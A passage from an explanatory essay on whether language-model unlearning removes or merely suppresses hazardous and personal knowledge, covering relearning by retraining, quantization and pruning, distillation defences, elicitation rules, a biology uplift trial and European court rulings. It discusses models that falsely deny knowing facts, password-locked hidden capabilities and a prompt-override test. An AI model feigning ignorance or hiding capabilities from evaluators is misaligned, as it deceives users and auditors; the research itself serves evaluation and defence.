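| After | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After retraining on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After retraining on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

After retraining on 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models returned to their original level. Refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, yet the RMU model recovered more of its score than the refusing model did. RMU's low score was therefore no better evidence of removal than a refusal would have been. However, as with the honesty training of the censored Chinese models, the scores don't show whether only the Assistant was withholding the answers.

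Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on text that is related to the missing facts but doesn't state them. They point out that an earlier relearning test by Lynch and colleagues used the first three Harry Potter novels, which contain direct answers to some of the test questions. In their own test on TOFU, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten invented authors, then retrained it on material that never mentioned one chosen book by each author. When asked to complete a list of one author's books, the original model gave the title "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", and the retrained model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again.

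They repeated this with Llama-2-7B and Eldan and Russinovich's method, leaving every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger" out of the retraining text. The unlearned model named a champion of house-elves' rights as "Emily", and the retrained one named Hermione Granger. On both datasets, the missing name came back more than 70 per cent of the time if unlearning had been shallow, and less often if it had been deeper. Deeper unlearning may have removed more knowledge, or blocked it in a way that took more retraining to undo. More retraining did not always help, since success on TOFU declined after about 40 updates.

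For hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues applied several gradient-based unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, to Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the models on general background from public articles that didn't directly answer any test question. The models answered 70 WMDP questions in their own words, and GPT-4 scored the replies. In one published example from Zephyr, the score fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after retraining. These scores are weaker evidence than a recovered book title because they measure an answer's relevance, not its correctness.

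Light retraining on text that doesn't contain a fact can still bring the fact back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this effect more to shared sentence structure than to shared subject matter, and reports that breaking up rigid patterns in the forget set suppresses it. That fits the evidence from translated and reworded questions, where the block often depended on the form of the question. A tester who chooses text on the right subject but in the wrong form might therefore see no recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

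### The objection that retraining teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some of these tests put new information into the model and then count it as recovered. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The model could not have stored anything about those authors, so the questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right option.

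Feng and colleagues also found that results depend on how a model has to answer. After retraining, unlearned models largely regained their original score on WMDP's biology questions when scored by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. The models recovered less when scored by the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially if they had been treated with NPO. Retraining also needed fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a comparison of 12 methods, likewise reports that letter scores can hide how much some methods damage a model's ability to write answers.

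The objection also applies to automated searches for a prompt that restores knowledge. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. Giving the right letter for 55 per cent of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. So a prompt could contain the answers, although this doesn't show that any search has put them there. When Feng and colleagues tried a search developed by Łucki and colleagues, accuracy was 53.9 per cent when the model answered by letter but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer.

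Feng and colleagues propose that future tests should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will actually use it, including open-ended questions. They recommend that researchers set and disclose a limit on how much information a test may add, and report results for several formats. They also suggest testing memorization. If a model can still reproduce a training passage from a prompt much shorter than the passage, unlearning has failed, but if it can't, unlearning may still have failed.

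The objection affects the earlier studies to different degrees. Łucki and colleagues scored letters only, so their figures may overstate what the models could explain, particularly for NPO. But the RMU model's gain after ten retain-set examples amounts to about 400 extra questions, and ten examples from general biology could not have supplied that many answers. They might have taught the model to exploit clues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, which had read little about the subject, still scored about 40 per cent on the same questions. This gives a rough idea of how far such clues can take a different model, and RMU's 61.6 per cent is well above it. (Feng and colleagues credit the RMU score of 62.4 per cent to retain-set examples, but Łucki and colleagues' own table credits it to the forget set.)

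Hu and colleagues' recovered titles are less exposed to this problem. A pattern shared by TOFU's authors can help a model pick a multiple-choice option, but is unlikely to make it write "Le Petit Sultan". Deeb and Roger anticipated the problem for the birthdays. When they retrained a model that had never learned any of them, its best score on the held-out group was 31.2 per cent. They had no comparable model for the facts from pre-training, so the independence of those groups is an assumption. It is most convincing for the historical events, where the options are four different years, and less so for WMDP questions, whose wording can give answers away. Their test also used only multiple-choice questions. The honesty training of censored Chinese models avoids both difficulties, because it covered unrelated subjects and the models answered in their own words.

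### Recovery with no new text at all

Compression offers a further test of this objection. Developers often round a model's weights to coarser values to save memory, a step called quantization. Rounding involves no training text, so it can't teach a model a fact. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports the average probability that three unlearned models gave to the right answers to forget-set questions after the researchers stored each weight in 8 bits or in 4. For comparison, the original model's average was 0.992 and the retrained reference's was 0.104.

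| Model | Gradient difference | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.033 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.672 | 0.210 | 0.649 |

Before rounding, all three models scored below the reference and would have passed a test based on their answers. Rounding the weights to 4 bits recovered 64 per cent of the knowledge lost relative to the reference in the model unlearned with gradient difference, 61 per cent with RMU and 12 per cent with SimNPO. *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization*, an earlier study of the same effect, suggests that this happens because unlearning methods usually change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Coarse rounding can then cancel many of the changes, while fine rounding preserves them.

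Łucki and colleagues obtained a similar result by setting 0.9 per cent of the RMU model's weights to zero, which raised its score on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9 to 54.0 per cent. They used the forget set to choose which weights to delete, so the procedure drew on some outside information, but that choice could hardly have encoded hundreds of answers. Both results are evidence that RMU suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it, and neither depends on what a model might learn during retraining.

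### Why the speed of relearning needs a comparison

When the retraining text contains the facts in the test, any capable model will eventually learn them, so the only sign of leftover knowledge is that the unlearned model learns them faster than the retrained reference. To use invented figures, an unlearned model that needs 50 updates to answer correctly probably kept a good deal if the reference needs 500, but very little if the reference needs 60. No particular ratio marks the point at which knowledge counts as removed, and some of the head start may come from related vocabulary rather than the facts.

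Slow relearning may also result from interference with learning, a possibility that Glarou and Jaggi's experiments raised, or from the tester's choice of training settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text to make retraining harder. After they searched more widely for suitable settings, retraining the RepNoise model produced accuracy as high as retraining the original model did, so a slow recovery under one set of settings would have been misleading.

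A retrained reference model is seldom available, but Deeb and Roger's design partly avoids the need for one, because a model that lacks the held-out facts should stay near chance however long it trains on the others. Their method works only if hidden knowledge can't resist retraining for long. According to the post about their study, this could fail if a developer trained a model to give hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password, and made that behaviour resistant to further training. A tester without the password would recover nothing, although the facts were still in the weights. The post says such resistance is unlikely to hold against a determined attacker with full access to the model.

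### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, could compare against a retrained reference because their models were very small. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a reference on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's output probabilities in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. By Ren and colleagues' formula, this is nearly perfect unlearning. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

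They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same reference. It produced much the same outputs, but learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The result was similar for arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Two models can therefore give almost the same answers while one retains far more of a skill that both appear to lack.

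Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. The reference model isn't available in practice, so Lee and colleagues next distilled models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The fresh copies relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than the models they had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the reference. The results were weaker when the original unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, for instance, the RMU model kept only 62 per cent accuracy on the wanted skills and still had 6.8 per cent on the unwanted ones, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for a method that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for every token.

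A fresh copy starts with no knowledge and learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, which explains why a hidden skill doesn't carry over. The same reasoning suggests that copying may not remove a fact the model withholds only when it writes as the Assistant. If the text used for copying includes other speakers, the copy could learn the fact from their lines. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, since their small models had no Assistant persona.

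Copying into an entirely fresh model costs about as much as training a new one, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights before distilling its outputs back into it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0 the weights are unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 they are fully random. Larger values of α slowed relearning but increased the computing needed to repair the model. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as the reference while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pre-training data, whereas filtering would require sorting all of it.

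The advantage was much smaller on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, with α at 0.25, to Gemma 2 2B. It slowed relearning, but the model's score on general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. They suspect they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in its original pre-training. The close match to a retrained reference holds for small models and broad skills, but nobody has yet shown it for individual hazardous facts in a large model.

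*DUET* (2026) also uses distillation, but copies a model whose prompt tells it to withhold answers. Telling that prompted model to ignore its instructions raised its score on Harry Potter questions from 4.52 to 37.62, close to the 39.99 of a model with no such prompt. The same request raised the distilled model's score only from 5.98 to 7.27. Moving the behaviour from the prompt into the weights made it harder to override, but this test used prompting, not retraining. If the distilled model started from weights that held the facts, Lee and colleagues' results with a bilingual model give good reason to expect that retraining would bring them back quickly.

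*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tested retraining. Its unlearning method adjusts each table of weights as a whole instead of changing every weight separately. After unlearning a tenth of a dataset, the models were retrained on a tenth of what they had unlearned. The study measured recovery by how much of an answer the models had to be given before they could complete it. NPO with the new kind of update stayed close to the retrained reference throughout, and RMU rebounded less than it did with ordinary updates. The study suggests RMU rebounded less because larger changes to a model's internal activity may take more retraining to undo. If so, longer retraining might still bring the answers back.

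## What a denial can prove about unlearning and hazardous knowledge

A tester needs a model's weights to retrain or compress it, and most people who use a chat assistant only type questions into a website. If the Assistant tells all of them that it has no information about a toxin, the developer has some grounds for saying that the product doesn't reveal that information, but poor grounds for saying that the model has unlearned it.

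### Four claims and the evidence they need

A developer who points to a denial could be making any of four claims: that the product doesn't output the knowledge for ordinary users, that no text prompt will make the model output it, that nobody with the weights can restore it with little effort, or that the model doesn't contain it.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Where it matters most |
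|---|---|---|---|
| The product does not tell ordinary users | Many realistic questions to the finished product, in its users' languages, with almost no disclosures | Disclosures at a rate that matters | Hosted services |
| No text prompt makes the model tell | Long, skilled attempts with other personas, languages, formats and automated searches, all of which fail | One prompt that works without containing the answer | Hosted services with determined misusers |
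| Nobody with the weights can cheaply restore the knowledge | Retraining, compression and changes inside the network, under a stated budget, recover no more than they would from a model that never had it | Recovery at much less than the cost of learning the material afresh | Released weights |
| The model does not hold the knowledge | Records showing that the texts were never in training, or a match with a retrained reference on every test, including relearning | Specific facts that the tester did not supply and the reference could not guess | Legal and scientific claims about erasure, and released weights |

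Denials bear most directly on the claim about ordinary users, and their number matters. Suppose a tester asks n independent questions and the product never discloses the answer. The highest disclosure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 denials in a row, the tester can be fairly confident that the disclosure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If users ask 100,000 such questions a month, that could still mean up to 100 disclosures. The estimate applies only if users ask the way the tester did, and a test in English is weak evidence about users who write in Russian.

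A disclosure rate that is tolerable with ordinary users can offer little protection against someone persistent. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disclosure, if the attempts are independent. Someone who also learns from each failure will probably do better. Testing can't prove that no prompt works, because there are too many possible prompts. A developer can at most report how hard skilled people tried, for how long, in which languages and with what knowledge of the safeguards.

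The claim that knowledge can be easily restored needs to specify a limit on text and computing power, since anyone with enough of both can teach a model almost anything. It also needs tests that don't supply the missing facts. Feng and colleagues warn that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning has worked, so "passed" or "failed" alone is hard to interpret.

A later claim among the four can be true while an earlier one is false, and vice versa. A model that has never encountered a fact can still give it to users if the product can search the web or if a user pastes in an article that contains it. The model may also need little training to learn the fact. Conversely, a model could contain a fact but have a safeguard that withstands more retraining than an attacker has the resources to do.

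For a hosted service, where the company keeps the weights and users send text, the claims about ordinary users and prompts matter most. The company can also watch for misuse and fix any leaks it finds. The claims about what someone could do with the weights become important if a thief gets the weights or the company lets customers train their own versions.

A company that releases its weights loses most of this control. Anyone can switch off the filters around the model, train away its refusals and share the result, and the company can't recall the copies. Some users might restore unlearned knowledge by accident when they round the weights to save memory. A denial from a released model therefore applies only to that version, and anyone who downloads the model may change it.

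### Why hazard tests remove the refusals

A developer who tests only the finished product can't distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that withholds it. The score mixes two quantities:

correct dangerous answers = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are correct

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a product answers 5 per cent of a set of hazardous questions and gets 80 per cent of those right, so it correctly answers 4 per cent of the whole set. A helpful-only version of the same model might answer every question and get 75 per cent right. If someone finds a way past the product's refusals, the share it answers correctly could rise from 4 per cent towards 75, and a developer who had tested only the product would have had no warning.

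A developer needs both tests. Testing the helpful-only version measures what the model could contribute if its refusals failed, and testing the finished product measures how often they do fail. A low score for the product can come from refusals rather than missing knowledge, and those refusals can keep the product safe even when the helpful-only version scores high.

A low score for the helpful-only version is more reassuring, but it may still understate the model's knowledge, because removing refusals doesn't remove every kind of withholding. The model may still give false answers, as the censored Qwen models do, or avoid particular words, as the Taboo models do. It may also only pretend to comply.

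The European Union's guidance addresses both problems. The European Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers how developers should test and secure the most advanced models. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted this chapter.

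The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation requirements in an appendix to the chapter. Companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods for bringing out what a model can do. The methods must minimise both under-elicitation, where a test misses an ability the model has, and deception by the model during the test. They must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and how the developer expects others to use it.

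Such methods include giving the model more computing time per question, letting it use tools, adding software that guides it through long tasks, improving the prompts, and fine-tuning it. Under this standard, a developer could hardly rely on a model's denial in response to a plain question. The requirement to match potential misusers also implies that tests should depend on how a model is released. A test should include the best prompts outsiders might devise if they can only send the model text, and the retraining they could afford if they can download its weights.

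The code's wording leaves room for judgment, because what counts as "state-of-the-art" changes as methods improve and developers have to decide which misusers to consider. Outside evaluators may also have too little access to a model, or too little time with it, to find a capability that the developer's own staff could have brought out.

Better elicitation brings back the problem of lucky guesses. In its comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute records tests that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This is a sensible way to model a patient attacker who can recognise a right answer. But on a four-choice question, five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76 per cent of the time. The measure is more informative for long written answers, which are hard to get right by chance.

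### What recovered text adds in a laboratory

Even recovering correct information from a model doesn't show that the model would enable someone to cause harm. That person would also have to recognise that the information is right, obtain materials and equipment, carry out the work, and notice when it has gone wrong. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't measure whether someone could do these things.

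The best evidence on the gap comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

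The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them laboratory safety but gave them no protocols, and the list of available supplies included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing an adeno-associated virus, a type that isn't known to cause disease in people. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

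Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the other 76 (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance across all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with language models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks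 into 22 steps, the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the low completion rates, the team added an analysis that pooled the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of at least some benefit.

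The group without language models is a baseline, like a retrained reference, because it shows how much people can do without the model's help. If a model reveals something that people could also have found with a search engine, the recovery is evidence about the unlearning but adds little to what anyone can do.

The participants' records suggest why fluent answers helped so little. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes when analysing DNA sequences and recommending particular materials. People with language models first requested materials sooner than the others, but asked for the right ones about as often. An expert might have noticed the models' errors, but a novice often can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with language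 models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The trial is weak evidence that language models make no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

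Its conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. The work was easier because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, and because the DNA assembly was simpler than in real projects. But the participants were beginners with four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those who had access to them never gave the models a picture of their work. The models date from mid-2025, and newer models or more experienced users might do better. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

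The team did remove one obstacle by using models without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. Removing the classifiers doesn't undo refusals learned in training, so the test may not have been equivalent to one with helpful-only models.

Recovering hazardous knowledge shows that a safeguard failed, but not how much harm could follow. Recoveries still matter despite the trial's results, because its participants lacked practical skill as well as information, and someone who already has the skill might need only the missing facts.

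### Whether suppressed output satisfies the law

In European data protection law, much depends on whether a model still contains information about identifiable people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, which guides the national authorities that enforce the law. The board says that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. The data may be stored as mathematical objects that look nothing like the original text, and someone may still be able to extract it.

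Data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. National authorities have to judge each model separately and consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

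An Assistant that denies knowing a person's address lowers the chance that a user will get it by asking. The denial protects much less against direct extraction, and not at all if the weights still hold the address and the company can read it out. Keeping the weights secret doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the legal test also covers what the company itself could do. A company that had only suppressed the output would so struggle to show that its model was anonymous. What it must do when someone asks it to erase their data is a separate legal question, but it would need more evidence than a denial to support a claim that the data was gone.

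In a German copyright case, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and the Regional Court of Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), orders OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics inside its models 4 and 4o and, separately, in the chatbot's answers. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

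Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers showed that the models had also memorised the lyrics. They did this by asking plain questions, such as what the words of a given song were, without a web search. Some of their tests used custom versions of the chatbot that were assigned the role of an expert who knows all lyrics and can recite them correctly. The court's definition of a copy requires only that the work has a physical form from which people can perceive it, directly or with technical help, so it doesn't depend on which character recites the words.

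OpenAI argued that users can provoke such output, and demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 questions. It asked for another word for "without breath", the definite article of a noun, and six times six, among other things. Joined together, the answers made up lines from two of the songs. This is the kind of false recovery in which the tester supplies the answer. The court agreed that users can provoke output this way, but it found GEMA's plain questions nothing like the riddle and considered the lyrics too long and complex to match by chance.

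The court also held that the lyrics need not be stored in one identifiable place in the model. It compared the weights to compressed music files, which count as copies although compression discards some of the sound. In the court's view, a copy can exist even if perceiving it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. This is the point most relevant to denials. The court acknowledged that some legal commentators disagree.

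On this reasoning, a company whose Assistant refused to recite the lyrics could comply with the order about answers and still breach the order about copies in the model. Suppression would, however, make the copies harder to prove. The court notes that researchers can also detect memorised text by measuring how certain a model is of each next word. If the model refuses only as the Assistant, that certainty may remain high once someone supplies the start of a song. A method such as NPO lowers it directly, so this test might miss lyrics that brief retraining would bring back.

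Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was appealing the ruling. The company says the decision rests on a misunderstanding of how models work. According to OpenAI, they learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that someone could retrieve. The Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reported that there was still no final decision at the end of July 2026.

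On 31 July, the same Munich court largely upheld another claim by GEMA, this time against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. According to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*, the court ruled that a stored work can be an unlawful copy even if users don't see it, provided that a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. That rule would be narrower than one that also covers copies retrievable only with access to the weights, and it might not cover a work that simple prompts can no longer retrieve after unlearning. Suno has announced an appeal. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a 2025 case about an image generator, however, the High Court of England and Wales found that the model did not store the training data. European courts therefore don't yet agree on what it means for a model to contain a work, so a company can't be sure whether stopping the output is enough.

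### Whether the Assistant should say "I don't know" or "I can't say"

A developer who wants to keep knowledge out of the Assistant's answers also has to decide what it will say instead. Marks and colleagues prefer "I can't say" to a denial, and their example is an Assistant told to keep its instructions secret. If a user asks what the instructions are, either reply protects the secret, but only "I can't say" is true, and an honest character would be unlikely to give a false denial.

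Their prediction that false denials would make the Assistant more willing to lie comes from their general rule about training, not from an experiment on denials. The insecure-code models give it some support, but an occasional false "I don't know" is a smaller and more common fault than sabotage, so it is much less certain how far its effects would spread.

Whether the Assistant's "I don't know" is false depends on what has happened to the knowledge. If a developer has removed it, the reply is true, and training the Assistant to admit ignorance should encourage honesty. If the knowledge is still in the model but blocked for every persona, the Assistant may be unable to reach it, so the reply could accurately describe what the Assistant can do while misleading people about what the model contains. If only the Assistant withholds the knowledge, the reply is false. A developer who can't tell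 these cases apart doesn't know whether the training rewards honesty or lying.

The same theory suggests a way to limit the damage. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act, though the behaviour may look alike. Similarly, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code did not become broadly malicious when the training prompts explicitly asked for it. A developer could likewise add to the training examples an explicit instruction to feign ignorance, so that a denial looked like obedience. This might protect the Assistant's character, but the user would still receive a false statement.

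Another option is for the Assistant to disclose that its reply is scripted. Marks and colleagues mention a standard reply to questions about whether an AI has feelings, in which the Assistant explains that its developer trained it to answer that way. An Assistant could do the same when asked about a dangerous subject. They also describe Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character for training to draw on. Such a document could present discretion as part of an honest character, so that the model could withhold information without portraying a liar.

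The case against "I can't say" is that it can give the secret away. Suppose an Assistant says "I can't say" whenever it holds a confidential fact and "I don't know" whenever it doesn't. A user who hears "I can't say" has learned that the fact is there. In general, if q is the probability that the model holds the fact before it replies, and s is how often it says "I can't say" when it doesn't hold the fact, then

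probability that it holds the fact after "I can't say" = q ÷ (q + s × (1 − q))

This assumes that the Assistant always says "I can't say" when it holds the fact. With q at 50 per cent, the reply raises the probability to 100 per cent if s is 0, and to 83 per cent if s is 20 per cent. If s is 100 per cent, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

This leak matters a great deal for some secrets. If someone asks whether a named patient appears in a set of records, confirming that there is something to hide may itself do the harm. A developer might also worry that "I can't say" will encourage people to keep trying to extract a dangerous recipe, while "I don't know" will send them elsewhere. A flat denial avoids both problems as long as people believe it. But once users know that an Assistant sometimes denies knowledge it has, they have less reason to believe it when it really doesn't know something.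 An auditor who trusts the denial could also wrongly record a dangerous capability as absent.

The formula suggests that the Assistant can avoid both lying and leaking information by giving the same answer whether or not it holds the fact. For instance, it can say that it doesn't discuss the subject and won't confirm whether it has information about it. This is true in either case and reveals nothing about the weights, provided that the Assistant gives the answer for the whole subject and not just for the questions it could answer. Users can then no longer learn when the Assistant really doesn't know something. That seems a small loss for most hazardous subjects, and the developer can still give evaluators a helpful-only version when they need to know what the model holds.
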